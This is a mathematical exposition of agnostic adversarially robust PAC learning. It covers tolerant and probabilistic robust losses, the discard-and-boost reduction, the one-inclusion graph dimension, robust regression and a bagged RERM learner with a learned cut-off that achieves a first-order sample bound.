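All these agnostic guarantees depend on the best robust error under $V$, which can be much higher than under $U$. Suppose the points 0.4 and 0.6 have labels 0 and 1 and equal probability, the radius is 0.09, and the tolerance is 20%. Under $U$, the perturbation sets are $[0.31, 0.49]$ and $[0.51, 0.69]$, and the threshold at 0.5 has robust error 0. Under $V$, the radius is 0.108, and the sets $[0.292, 0.508]$ and $[0.492, 0.708]$ overlap. The best robust error rises to 1/2, so the tolerant guarantee allows a robust error of $1/2 + \varepsilon$, while a classifier that always answers 1 already achieves 1/2.

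With the larger sets, the threshold at 0.5 fails on both points, so RERM avoids it. The threshold at 0.491 and the constant classifier 1 both fail only on the left-hand point, so they have the same training error and RERM can return either. Yet under $U$ the threshold at 0.491 has robust error 0 and the constant classifier has robust error 1/2. Ordinary RERM with radius 0.09 finds a threshold with zero robust error once it has seen both points.

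The guarantee is more useful if a good classifier exists at the larger radius. Training with radius 0.09 and a tolerance of 20% then gives a robust error of at most $\varepsilon$ against an adversary with radius 0.075, so tolerance slightly reduces the protected radius. But this requires knowing roughly where the best robust error starts to rise, and on real data that error may rise gradually, with no safe radius to choose.

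### Allowing a few bad perturbations

Raman and colleagues relax the problem in another way, by changing the loss so that a classifier has to be right on most perturbations rather than all of them. Their loss counts an example as a mistake if the classifier is wrong with probability above $\rho$ under a randomly drawn perturbation, such as a uniformly random shift within a ball.

This change alone is not enough for proper learning. For every $\rho$ below 1, there is a class with $d \le 1$ on which every proper learner fails, even if some classifier in the class has zero loss. The difficulty is the sharp cut-off at $\rho$, where a tiny change in the share of bad perturbations can change the loss from 0 to 1.

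Losses that change gradually with this share, such as the share divided by $\rho$ and capped at 1, do not have the problem. Raman and colleagues prove uniform convergence for such losses over every class of finite VC dimension, so minimising the loss on the sample learns agnostically. This holds because the share is an average over perturbations. For each fixed shift, the classifier's errors on the shifted inputs form an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most $d$, and averaging over shifts does not make the class any richer.

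A gradual loss can also be used only in the proof, so that the learner never has to compute it. Suppose the learner minimises the sharp loss with a stricter cut-off $\rho^* < \rho$. A gradual loss that rises from 0 at $\rho^*$ to 1 at $\rho$ lies between the sharp losses at the two cut-offs. Uniform convergence of this gradual loss is enough to show that the learner's loss at cut-off $\rho$ is at most $\varepsilon$ above the best loss at cut-off $\rho^*$.

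The same argument gives a guarantee for ordinary RERM on every class of finite VC dimension, including the class on which proper learners fail. With a sample of order $d/(\rho^2\varepsilon^2)$, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on $\delta$, RERM's classifier is wrong at more than a fraction $\rho$ of the perturbations for at most a share $R^* + \varepsilon$ of examples. If $R^* = 0.30$, $\rho = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, then the classifier is right at 99% or more of the perturbations for at least 65% of examples. The guarantee holds in the agnostic setting and for any fixed way of drawing the perturbations.

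These guarantees cover only random perturbations. An adversary who can search $U(x)$ will look for the remaining 1%, so the classifier's robust error can still be close to 1. Reducing $\rho$ helps only slowly, because the bound grows 100-fold each time $\rho$ falls tenfold.

### What tolerance still offers

Tolerance is no longer needed to save examples. Montasser points out that his realisable bound removes the factor $\log k$ when the number of perturbations is bounded, and the dependence on $p$ and $\gamma$ in tolerant learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri do the same for the agnostic setting. Their learner competes with the best classifier under $U$, and the lowest robust error under $U$ is never higher than the lowest under $V$, so their guarantee implies the tolerant one. For CIFAR-10 images and a tolerance of 20%, the agnostic tolerant bound contains a factor $p(\log(1+1/\gamma) + \log p)$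 of about 30,000, which the 2026 bound does not have.

Tolerance still allows a simpler learner. Montasser's learner makes on the order of $d^*$ calls to RERM, while the learners of Ashtiani and colleagues each make one. Their output differs from a member of $H$ only within $\gamma r$ of that member's decision boundary, so it is nearly proper. With large neural networks, one network with a smoothing step is much easier to train and store than hundreds of networks that vote.

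The agnostic version is less practical because the learner has to run RERM over grid points, and the number of these in each $V(x)$ grows exponentially with the dimension. For halfspaces under norm-bounded perturbations, RERM is a proper agnostic learner without a vote or tolerance. Its sample size has the optimal order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, although finding the best halfspace can be computationally hard.

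## Discarding the examples that cannot be fitted, then boosting

When uniform convergence fails, RERM has no agnostic guarantee. The oldest alternative turns any realisable learner into an agnostic learner. David, Moran and Yehudayoff used it in *On statistical learning via the lens of compression* (2016) for ordinary classification with many labels, where uniform convergence can also fail. Montasser and colleagues adapted it to the robust loss in 2019.

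Boosting on the full sample fails because most of the weight ends up on examples that no classifier can fit all at once. The reduction therefore discards the fewest examples needed for some member of $H$ to robustly fit the rest, then boosts only on the examples it kept.

### The procedure

Let $A$ be a realisable robust learner that needs $M$ examples to reach a robust error of at most 1/3 with probability at least 2/3. Given a sample $S$ of $m$ examples, the agnostic learner proceeds as follows.

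1. Run RERM on $S$ and keep the examples that its classifier robustly fits. Call this part of the sample $S'$. No member of $H$ robustly fits a larger part, because it would then make fewer robust mistakes than RERM's classifier.
2. Give all examples in $S'$ equal weight.
3. Find $M$ examples in $S'$ from which $A$ learns a classifier $h_t$ with weighted robust error of at most 1/3.
4. Lower the weight of every example on which $h_t$ is robustly correct, rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 3.
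5. After $T = 1 + 48\ln|S'|$ rounds, rounded up, output the majority vote of $h_1, \dots, h_T$.

With weights $D_t$ and step size $\alpha$, the rule in step 4 is

$$D_{t+1}(x,y) \;\propto\; D_t(x,y)\cdot\begin{cases} e^{-2\alpha} & \text{if } h_t(z) = y \text{ for every } z \in U(x),\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Montasser and colleagues set $\alpha = 1/8$.

Step 3 can always succeed. RERM's classifier makes no robust mistakes on $S'$, so every weighting of $S'$ is a robustly realisable distribution. If the learner draws $M$ examples at random from any such distribution, $A$ reaches a weighted error of 1/3 with probability at least 2/3. Suitable examples therefore exist, and the learner can find them by repeating the draw.

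The guarantee for $A$ does not cover a single run on all of $S'$, because it requires independent examples from a fixed distribution and RERM chose $S'$ after looking at every label. The learner also cannot keep RERM's classifier, which fits $S'$ perfectly but may fail on new data, as in the 300-input class. In the reduction, $A$ only has to do well on weighted versions of $S'$, and the learner can draw as many independent examples from these as it likes. A separate argument covers performance on new data.

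### Why the vote is as good as the best classifier on the sample

Let $n = |S'|$. We ignore the rescaling, so the total weight starts at 1 and shrinks. In each round, $h_t$ is robustly correct on examples that carry at least 2/3 of the current weight. The update multiplies their weight by $e^{-1/4} \approx 0.779$, so the total falls by at least 14.7%. After $T$ rounds, the total is at most about $0.853^T$.

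Now suppose that at most half of the classifiers are robustly correct on some example. Its weight started at $1/n$ and shrank in at most $T/2$ rounds, so it is still at least $e^{-T/8}/n \approx 0.882^T/n$. This falls more slowly than $0.853^T$, the upper bound on the total weight of the sample. Once $T$ is a large enough multiple of $\ln n$, the example would therefore weigh more than the whole sample, which is impossible, so no such example exists.

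For a general step size, the same argument shows that the share of classifiers that are robustly correct on any given example of $S'$ is at least

$$\frac23 - \frac23\alpha - \frac{\ln n}{2\alpha T}.$$

With $\alpha = 1/8$ and $T = 1 + 48\ln n$, this is more than 1/2. If more than half of the classifiers are robustly correct on $x$, they outvote the rest at every point of $U(x)$. The vote therefore makes no robust mistakes on $S'$.

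On the full sample, the vote can fail only on the discarded examples. RERM's classifier fails on all of these and on nothing else, so

$$\hat R_U(\hat h) \;\le\; \frac{m - |S'|}{m} \;=\; \min_{h\in H}\hat R_U(h).$$

The vote's predictions on the discarded examples don't affect the guarantee, because the robust loss on an example is at most 1 and the best classifier already has loss 1 on each of these. The guarantee therefore holds whether a discarded example has a wrong label, conflicts with another example, or can't be fitted robustly by any classifier in $H$. It also doesn't matter which of several largest fittable parts RERM selects. With the conflicting pair from earlier, RERM may discard either point, and the vote fails on one point in both cases.

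This argument works only when the loss has two possible values. Suppose a loss of 1/2 were also possible, and the best classifier had a loss of 1/2 on each of 800 discarded examples. The vote could have a loss of 1 on each of them, for a total of 800, compared with the best classifier's 400. No other proof can remove this restriction in general, because David and colleagues construct a learning problem with three loss values in which realisable learning is possible but agnostic learning is not.

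### From the sample to new data

Each voter is the output of $A$ on $M$ examples, so an ordered list of $k = TM$ examples determines the vote. The agnostic compression bound from earlier therefore applies. With probability at least $1 - \delta/2$, the vote's true robust error exceeds its error on the sample by at most $\sqrt{(k\ln m + \ln(2/\delta))/(2(m-k))}$.

The vote makes no more robust mistakes on the sample than $h^*$, the best classifier in $H$. Since $h^*$ doesn't depend on the sample, a single use of Hoeffding's inequality shows that its error on the sample exceeds $R^*$ by at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2m}$, again with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. Adding the two gaps and solving for $m$ gives a sample size of order

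$$\frac{M}{\varepsilon^2}\log^2\frac{M}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta.$$

One of the two logarithms comes from the number of boosting rounds, which grows like $\ln m$. The other comes from the $m^k$ possible lists of examples. The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ comes from estimating an error rate that isn't zero.

$M$ is the number of examples that $A$ needs to reach an error of 1/3, whatever the final accuracy $\varepsilon$. It therefore doesn't matter here how many more examples a realisable learner would need to reduce its error from 1/3 to 1%.

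The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ also overstates the cost when few examples have to go. David and colleagues use a finer inequality, in which the gap between the error on the sample and the true error is at most

$$\sqrt{a\,\hat R_U(\hat h)} + a, \qquad a = 50\,\frac{k\log(m/k) + \log(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

They state the bound for any loss between 0 and 1, including the robust loss. If RERM discards nothing, the first term vanishes and the gap shrinks like $1/m$, up to logarithms, as in the realisable setting. If it discards a fixed share of the sample, the first term dominates for large $m$ and shrinks only like $1/\sqrt m$.

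### What the constants cost

Suppose a sample has 10,000 examples and RERM discards 800. The remaining 9,200 require 440 boosting rounds. If each weak classifier is trained on 50 examples, the vote depends on a list of 22,000 examples, more than twice the size of the sample. The proof relies on examples outside the list, and there may be none, so the bound gives no guarantee in this case.

The formula for $T$ gives somewhat more rounds than needed. Tracking the weights exactly, as in the argument with 0.853 and 0.882, shows that 265 rounds are enough, but the list then has 13,250 entries, which is still too many. Even if each weak classifier needed only one example, the 440-round formula would allow a gap of 0.46 between the error on the sample and the true error, at 99% confidence. With 50 examples per weak classifier, reaching an excess robust error of 0.05 takes about 170 million examples.

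Fifty is also optimistic. The leave-one-out bound of $60d$ guarantees that binomial bagging reaches an average error of 1/3 only with about $180d$ examples, or 1,800 for $d = 10$.

This calculation shows that we cannot use the bound to certify a classifier trained on a dataset of ordinary size. The vote still makes at most 800 robust mistakes on the sample, regardless of the constants, and it may do much better on new data than the bound suggests.

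### Better realisable learners

Any improvement in the realisable setting carries over through $M$. The reduction has produced three agnostic bounds in this way:

| Realisable learner | Order of $M$ | Agnostic sample size, without the $\delta$ term |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting and compression (2019) | $d\,d^*\log(d\,d^*)$ | $\dfrac{d\,d^*\log(d\,d^*)}{\varepsilon^2}\log^2\dfrac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon}$ |
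| One-inclusion graph (2022) | $\mathfrak D_U$ | $\dfrac{\mathfrak D_U}{\varepsilon^2}\log^2\dfrac{\mathfrak D_U}{\varepsilon}$ |
| Bagged RERMs (2026) | $d$ | $\dfrac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\log^2\dfrac{d}{\varepsilon}$ |

Montasser and colleagues introduced $\mathfrak D_U$ in 2022 as a dimension for each pair of a class and a choice of perturbation sets. It comes from a graph whose vertices, for a fixed $n$, are the collections of $n$ labelled examples that some member of $H$ robustly fits. An edge joins two collections if they share $n-1$ examples and their remaining examples have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets.

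A learner that has seen the $n-1$ shared examples must label a point $z$ in the overlap without knowing which collection is the true one. Choosing a label for $z$ in effect points the edge towards one of them. If the other is true, the learner makes a robust mistake on the example it had not seen. The leave-one-out error of a collection is thus the number of its examples that have an edge pointing away from the collection. The 2022 learner points the edges so that the largest such number is as small as possible.

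In the simple case of the conflicting pair, a learner with no training data has no basis for choosing a label for 0.5, because the adversary could have moved either 0.4 or 0.6 there. Once the learner has seen 0.4 with label 0, it answers 0. No classifier robustly fits both points, so the collection containing both is not in the graph.

$\mathfrak D_U$ is the largest $n$ for which some finite part of this graph has the property that every orientation of its edges gives at least $n/3$ leave-one-out mistakes on some collection. With $\mathfrak D_U$ training examples, the learner therefore has an expected robust error of at most 1/3, which is enough for boosting. The discard step is essential because this learner is useless on a sample that no classifier can fit.

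$\mathfrak D_U$ is at most a constant times $d$, but it can be much smaller. For example, halfspaces through the origin with infinitely many features have infinite $d$, so bounds in terms of $d$ give no guarantee. If the adversary can change all but the first $p$ features at will, a learner can use those $p$ features, ignore the others, and learn a halfspace in $p$ dimensions. $\mathfrak D_U$ is therefore at most of order $p$, up to logarithms.

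The 2022 learner also uses the perturbation sets of points outside the training data, which other learners do not use. Suppose the inputs come in groups of three, consisting of a point that always has label 1, a point that always has label 0, and a middle point. Every member of $H$ labels the outer points correctly, and $H$ contains every labelling of the middle points. In each group, the adversary can move exactly one of the outer points to the middle, chosen in advance by a coin toss. A learner with access to all of $U$ can label every middle point correctly without any training data. RERM uses only the perturbation sets of training examples, so it has no information about the correct middle label in groups it has not seen. Montasser and colleagues prove that for any learner restricted in this way and any sample size, some outcome of the coin tosses makes the expected robust error at least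 1/6. This doesn't contradict the guarantees for bagged RERMs, because $d$ is infinite here as well.

For classes of finite VC dimension, bagging is far more practical than building a graph of all possible datasets. Montasser runs RERM once on the full sample to find $S'$ and then boosts, using bagged RERMs with accuracy and confidence parameters of 1/3 as the weak learner. The final classifier is a majority vote of majority votes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its excess robust error is of order

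$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log^2 m + \log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

after at most on the order of $d^*(\log m + \log(1/\delta))$ calls to RERM. Each round needs about $d^*$ calls, and there are about $\log m$ rounds. The term $\log(1/\delta)$ allows for rounds in which the weak learner misses its target and has to try again.

With 10,000 examples, $d = 10$ and $d^* = 1{,}024$, 440 rounds require about 450,000 calls, ignoring constants. If $d^*$ is also 10, as for halfspaces in nine dimensions, they require 4,400. The 2019 realisable learner would need on the order of $10^{40}$ calls. Boosting rounds run one after another, so calls can run in parallel only within a round.

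Only the first call to RERM has to minimise robust mistakes on a sample that no classifier fits. Later calls are on parts of $S'$, where RERM just has to find a classifier without robust mistakes. If the first call returns a classifier that makes 900 robust mistakes instead of the minimum of 800, the learner can still boost on the examples that classifier fits, but the vote may make up to 900 robust mistakes on the sample. The guarantee therefore worsens by exactly the number of extra mistakes in the first call. With some forms of access to $H$ or $U$, the learner cannot carry out this first step at all.

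Boosting also requires checking which examples each weak classifier gets robustly correct. Montasser notes that the agnostic learner is efficient only if the robust loss is efficient to compute, a condition the realisable version doesn't need. Each weak classifier is itself a vote, so the check means searching $U(x)$ for a point where half of the voters are wrong.

The factor $\log^2 m$ is about 85 for $m = 10{,}000$ examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri remove it with a learner that neither discards examples nor boosts.

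### Regression

In regression, the labels and predictions are numbers, here between 0 and 1. The robust loss of a predictor $h$ is its largest error over the perturbation set, raised to some power $p \ge 1$:

$$\sup_{z\in U(x)} |h(z) - y|^p.$$

A predictor can now be partly wrong on an example, which undermines both the discarding and the boosting. On a discarded example, the final predictor can now do worse than the best one. Boosting also fails, because a predictor that is off by 0.1 on every example has an average error of 0.1 under every weighting, so changing the weights cannot lead the learner to a better predictor.

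Attias and Hanneke (2022), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*, first count an example as a mistake if the error reaches a cut-off $\eta$ anywhere in $U(x)$. This makes the loss 0 or 1 again, so the learner can discard examples and boost as before. The learner competes with the best predictor at cut-off $\eta$, but its own mistakes are counted at a slightly larger cut-off $\eta + \beta$.

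The slack $\beta$ is necessary because a class of real-valued functions can contain arbitrarily fine variations. The fat-shattering dimension replaces the VC dimension and does not count variations smaller than a scale $\gamma$. It is the size of the largest set of points that can each be given a reference level so that, for every way of labelling the points "above" or "below", some function in the class is at least $\gamma$ above or below each level as labelled. Its dual version can again be exponentially larger. Attias and Hanneke need a number of examples proportional, up to logarithms, to the product of the two dimensions at scale $\beta$, divided by $\varepsilon$ in the realisable case and by $\varepsilon^2$ in the agnostic case.

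A single cut-off is not enough for the original loss, because the best predictor may have large errors on some examples and small ones on others. Suppose $p = 1$ and the best predictor is exact on half of the examples and off by 0.4 on the other half, for an average loss of 0.2. With a cut-off just above 0.4, the learner keeps every example but may be off by 0.4 on all of them. With a cut-off of 0.05, it discards half of the examples and may be off by as much as 1 on those, so its average loss can exceed 0.5.

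Attias and Hanneke give every training example its own cut-off instead. The learner finds the predictor with the lowest average robust loss on the sample and records its error on each example. These errors, plus a small tolerance, become the cut-offs. The best predictor meets all of them, so the learner discards nothing. In the example, the cut-offs are slightly above 0 on one half and slightly above 0.4 on the other, and a predictor that meets them has an average loss only slightly above 0.2. The main technical step is to prove that, without an adversary, a predictor that meets the cut-offs on a large enough sample also comes close to the best predictor's errors on most new examples.

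To handle the adversary, the learner combines many such predictors. One version outputs their average. If the class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, this average is also in the class, so the learner is proper. Proper learning is impossible for some binary classes, which are not convex. The drawback of averaging is a sample bound proportional to the dual fat-shattering dimension times the cube of the fat-shattering dimension, divided by $\varepsilon^5$.

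The other version outputs the median in place of the majority vote. If more than half of the predictors stay within an example's cut-off on all of $U(x)$, so does their median. The bound for this version is only the product of the two dimensions, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. In both versions, the dimensions are taken at scale $\varepsilon/p$ and the bounds omit logarithmic factors.

The proofs again use compression, which was not an obvious choice for agnostic regression. Under squared loss, the best constant prediction is the mean of all the labels, and no fixed number of examples determines that mean exactly. *Agnostic Sample Compression Schemes for Regression* (2018) notes that David and colleagues' negative result had raised doubts about whether compression could work for agnostic learning of real-valued functions. Attias and Hanneke avoid this problem by requiring only a loss close to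 the best achievable on the sample. For the setting without an adversary, *An Agnostic Sample Compression Scheme for Squared Loss of Near-Linear Size* has since reduced the size of such approximate schemes to nearly linear in the fat-shattering dimension, but Attias and Hanneke's robust bounds still contain the dual dimension as a factor.

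## Bagging with a learned threshold

Like their realisable learner, Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic learner runs RERM on random subsets of the sample and lets the resulting classifiers vote. It outputs 1 when the share of classifiers that output 1 reaches a threshold, which it chooses using held-out data instead of fixing it at 1/2. This removes the reduction's $\log^2 m$ factor and gives a sample bound that falls smoothly to the realisable one as $R^*$ approaches 0.

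### The learner

For a sample $S$ of $n$ examples and a subset $A$ of it, let $h_A$ be the classifier that RERM returns on $A$. The score of an input $z$ is the share of all subsets whose classifier answers 1 there:

$$b_S(z) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{A \subseteq S} h_A(z).$$

Given $m \ge 6$ examples, the learner proceeds as follows.

1. Let $k$ be $m/3$, rounded down.
2. For each $t$ from $k$ to $2k-1$, compute the score $b_t$ from the first $t$ examples.
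3. Average these $k$ scores into a single score $g$.
4. For each cut-off $u$ between 0 and 2, consider the classifier that answers 1 wherever $g(z) \ge u$, and count its robust mistakes on examples $2k+1$ to $3k$. Pick the cut-off with the fewest mistakes, or the largest such cut-off if there are several.
5. Output the classifier with that cut-off.

With 30,000 examples, the scores come from the first 10,000 examples, the first 10,001, and so on up to the first 19,999. The last 10,000 examples determine the cut-off, and only the proof uses example 20,000. With a cut-off of 0 the classifier always answers 1, and with any cut-off above 1 it always answers 0. The learner doesn't need $d$, $\delta$ or $R^*$ as inputs.

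In the earlier example with five classifiers and 20 inputs, rounding at 1/2 made the vote worse than any single classifier. Using held-out data, the learner would choose a cut-off of 0.40 instead, which gives a robust error of 0.

### Retained and omitted examples

The proof begins with leave-one-out errors on a fixed sample of $n$ examples. Let $r$ be the smallest number of robust mistakes that any member of $H$ makes on this sample. For each example $i$, the score is computed from the other $n-1$ examples. Let $p_i$ be the largest share of wrong votes at any point of $U(x_i)$, and let $z_i$ be a point where this maximum is attained. The loss on example $i$ is $p_i$ itself, whereas a majority vote would turn $p_i = 0.6$ into a full mistake. The aim is to show that the sum of the $p_i$ is not much larger than $r$.

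The random subset $A$ retains each example independently with probability $1/2$. We then count the points $z_i$ that $h_A$ gets wrong, separately for omitted and retained examples.

If $A$ omits example $i$, then $A$ is a uniformly random subset of the other examples, so $h_A$ is wrong at $z_i$ with probability $p_i$. $A$ omits each example with probability 1/2, so the expected number of errors on omitted examples is $\frac12\sum_i p_i$.

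When $R^*$ is positive, $h_A$ can also be wrong on retained examples, which is where the realisable counting argument failed. But RERM picked $h_A$ to minimise robust mistakes on $A$ over all of $H$, so $h_A makes no more of them there than the best classifier for the whole sample does. That classifier makes $r$ robust mistakes on the sample, and on average half of them are in $A$. The expected number of robust mistakes $h_A$ makes on retained examples is therefore at most $r/2$.

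Combining the two gives

$$\sum_i p_i \;\le\; r + 2\,\mathbb E\big[\text{errors on omitted examples} - \text{errors on retained examples}\big].$$

The difference on the right measures overfitting, since a classifier usually does better on the examples it was trained on. To bound it, give example $i$ the sign $\varepsilon_i = +1$ if $A$ omits it and $-1$ if $A$ retains it. The difference is then the sum of the signs of the examples where $h_A$ errs. It is at most what we get by choosing, for each outcome of the coin tosses, the member of $H$ that makes this sum largest:

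$$\mathbb E_\varepsilon \max_{h\in H} \sum_i \varepsilon_i\,\mathbf 1[h(z_i)\ne y_i].$$

This is called a Rademacher average, and it measures how well the class can fit random signs. If $H$ has only one member, the average is 0, because each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. If $H$ shatters the points, some member errs on exactly the examples with positive signs, so the average is $n/2$.

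For a class of VC dimension $d$, the average is at most of order $\sqrt{dn}$. A sum of $n$ random signs is typically of size $\sqrt n$, and the largest of $N$ such sums is on average at most $\sqrt{2n\ln N}$. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, there are at most $(en/d)^d$ error patterns. This gives a bound of order $\sqrt{dn}$ with an extra logarithm, which a finer argument removes. For example, with the class of thresholds and 10,000 different points on the line, all with label 0, each threshold misclassifies the points to its right, and the largest sum of signs over any such group is about 80 on average.

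The leave-one-out bound is therefore

$$\sum_i p_i \le r + C\sqrt{dn},$$

and a bound on the Rademacher average that Mathiasen and colleagues use for ordinary learning gives $C = 60$. The 400 failures in the earlier example of label noise are compatible with this bound, because $r$ is also 400 there.

The size of the perturbation sets doesn't matter, for the same reason as in the realisable proof. Each $z_i$ depends on the sample but not on the coin tosses, so the Rademacher average involves only the ordinary errors of $H$ at $n$ fixed points.

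### Forgiving the first part of each loss

Dividing the extra term $C\sqrt{dn}$ by $n$ gives an excess error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. This is the right order when $R^*$ is large, but far too large when $R^* = 0$, because the realisable learner's error is of order $d/n$.

Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore count only the part of each loss above a small level $\alpha$, so that a loss of 0.6 counts as $0.6 - \alpha$ and any loss below $\alpha$ counts as 0. Let $I$ be the set of examples with $p_i > \alpha$. The argument about retained and omitted examples works for these examples alone, so

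$$\sum_{i\in I}(p_i - \alpha) \;\le\; r + C\sqrt{d|I|} - \alpha|I| \;\le\; r + \frac{C^2 d}{4\alpha}.$$

The second inequality holds because $C\sqrt{d|I|} - \alpha|I|$ is largest at $|I| = C^2d/(4\alpha^2)$, where it equals $C^2d/(4\alpha)$.

An extra term of order $\sqrt{dn}$ has become one of order $d/\alpha$, which doesn't depend on the sample size. With $d = 10$, a million examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the first term is about 3,200 and the second is 100, ignoring constants. Quadrupling the number of examples would double only the first term.

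The level $\alpha$ appears only in the proof. The learner forgives nothing, and the choice of $\alpha$ can wait until the end.

### Reading the sample forwards and backwards

To get a high-probability guarantee for new data, the proof tests each score $b_t$ on example $t+1$, as in the realisable setting. Let $X_t$ be the loss of $b_t$ on that example, after forgiving $\alpha$.

As before, $X_t$ is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss of $b_t$ when we read the sample forwards. When we read it backwards, the expected value of $X_t$ is the average leave-one-out loss on the first $t+1$ examples. By the bound above, this average is at most

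$$\frac{1}{t+1}\left(\text{robust mistakes of } h^* \text{ on these examples} + \frac{C^2d}{4\alpha}\right),$$

where $h^*$ is the best classifier in $H$ on the distribution. In the realisable setting $h^*$ makes no mistakes. Here their number is random, so the proof has to control it too.

Hoeffding's inequality would be too weak for this, because its error term is of order $\sqrt k$ for $k$ examples even when nearly all losses are 0. The proof uses a multiplicative inequality instead. If losses between 0 and 1 have expected values that add up to $M$, then for any fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, their sum is at most

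$$(1+\lambda)M + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. A similar inequality bounds $M$ in terms of the sum. Suppose $h^*$ fails on one example in 1,000, so that we expect 10 mistakes among 10,000 examples. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality allows 162 mistakes, and the multiplicative one with $\lambda = 1/2$ allows 24.

The proof uses these inequalities three times with $\lambda = \alpha$: for the forward reading, for the backward reading and for the mistakes of $h^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, the average expected loss of the scores $b_t$, after forgiving $\alpha$, is at most

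$$(1+\alpha)^3R^* + C'\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha k}$$

for some constant $C'$.

The averaged score $g$ satisfies the same bound. At every perturbation, its share of wrong votes is the average of the shares for the $b_t$, and an adversary who must pick one perturbation against all the $b_t$ can do no more damage than one who picks a separate perturbation against each. In the realisable setting, turning the $f_t$ into one classifier introduced a factor of 2. That factor is absent here because we have not yet rounded $g$.

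### Why one cut-off is good enough

The learner still has to turn $g$ into a classifier by choosing a cut-off. To see that a good one exists, suppose we draw it uniformly at random between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. If the share of wrong votes is at most $p$ everywhere in $U(x)$, the classifier fails on that example with probability at most $(p-\alpha)/(1-2\alpha)$, or never if $p$ is below $\alpha$. The expected robust error for a random cut-off is therefore at most the expected loss of $g$ in excess of $\alpha$, divided by $1-2\alpha$. At least one cut-off does no worse than this average.

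In the example with five classifiers, the average share of wrong votes was 0.30, so a random cut-off between 0 and 1 has an expected robust error of 0.30. The cut-off of 1/2 has a robust error of 0.50, so some other cut-offs must have errors below 0.30.

Finding a good cut-off from data is a one-dimensional problem. An example with label 0 fails exactly when the highest score in $U(x)$ is at or above the cut-off, and an example with label 1 fails exactly when the lowest score in $U(x)$ is below it. We can therefore replace each held-out example with a single number. Suppose six held-out examples give these values:

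| Label | Score that matters | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | highest in $U(x)$ | 0.10, 0.35, 0.70 |
| 1 | lowest in $U(x)$ | 0.40, 0.45, 0.95 |

A cut-off of 0.50 fails on three examples, those at 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. A cut-off of 0.40 fails only on the example at 0.70, and no cut-off does better.

Whatever $H$ and $U$ are, this is the ordinary problem of learning a threshold on the line, which has VC dimension 1. Held-out data also has the advantage that $g$ doesn't depend on it. For this problem, Mathiasen and colleagues proved that the chosen cut-off exceeds the best possible error $Q$ by at most a constant times

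$$\sqrt{\frac{Q\log(1/\delta)}{k}} + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{k},$$

so the step adds no further dependence on $d$.

### The bound between the two settings

Putting the steps together, the learner's robust error is at most

$$R^* + C\left(\alpha R^* + \frac{B}{\alpha}\right), \qquad B = \frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m},$$

with a new constant $C$, for any $\alpha$ up to 1/8. A large $\alpha$ makes the multiplicative errors large, and a small one makes $B/\alpha$ large. When $R^*$ is large compared with $B$, the two balance at an $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt{B/R^*}$, and each is then of order $\sqrt{BR^*}$. When $R^* = 0$, there is nothing to balance. We can take $\alpha = 1/8$, and the excess error is of order $B$. Since the learner doesn't use $\alpha$, the proof can choose the best value for the true $R^*$. This gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

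$$R_U(\hat h) \le R^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*(d+\log(1/\delta))}{m}} + \frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

Statisticians call this a first-order bound, because the excess error depends on the error of the best classifier. At $R^* = 0$ the first term disappears and the bound is the realisable one. At a fixed positive $R^*$, the first term dominates for large $m$, and the number of examples grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. In general, the number needed for excess robust error $\varepsilon$ is of order

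$$\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big)\left(\frac1\varepsilon + \frac{R^*}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

To see the scale, set $C = 1$ and $d+\log(1/\delta) = 13$, which corresponds to $d = 10$ and 95% confidence. The bound then gives these sample sizes:

| $R^*$ | Excess 0.01 | Excess 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,800 | 34,000 |
| 0.01 | 3,400 | 155,000 |
| 0.05 | 8,900 | 676,000 |
| 0.2 | 28,500 | 2.6 million |

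Reducing the target excess tenfold takes ten times as many examples at $R^* = 0$ and about 92 times as many at $R^* = 0.2$. But the bound on the number of examples does not jump as $R^*$ rises from zero, and when $R^*$ equals the target excess, the bound is only 2.6 times its value at $R^* = 0$. The number of extra examples therefore depends on how large $R^*$ is relative to the target excess. If the target excess is 1% and the best classifier fails on one example in 1,000, the learner does not need many more examples than it would at $R^* = 0$.

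These figures only illustrate scale. Hanneke and Shaeiri don't work out $C$, but the lemma they use for choosing the cut-off has a constant of 223,000. If $C$ were that large, the 1,300 examples in the first row would become 290 million. Comparing rows is more informative than looking at any single entry, though the comparison also depends on the constants in front of the two terms.

### Optimal over all perturbation sets

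No learner can improve this bound by more than a constant factor for every class and every choice of perturbation sets. If $U(x) = \{x\}$, robust learning is ordinary learning, where a matching lower bound goes back to a 1996 textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. Mathiasen and colleagues state it for every learner, including improper and randomised ones. For each VC dimension and each value of the best error, outside some trivial cases, some class and distribution give the learner an excess error of at least a constant times the same two terms, with probability at least $\delta$.

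Until August 2026, nobody knew whether any learner could match this lower bound even without an adversary. The best earlier guarantee had an extra factor of $\log^5(m/d)$ in the second term, and the guarantee for plain empirical risk minimisation has extra logarithms in both terms. Mathiasen and colleagues closed the gap with a learner based on a graph of all possible labellings of the sample. In their proof, they also toss a coin for each example and compare errors on the two halves, but they use the result to choose a direction for each edge of the graph. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the vote shares themselves as the predictor, which shortens the proof, even for ordinary learning, and extends it to any perturbation sets. They disclose that the main ideas came from a long exchange with two language models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

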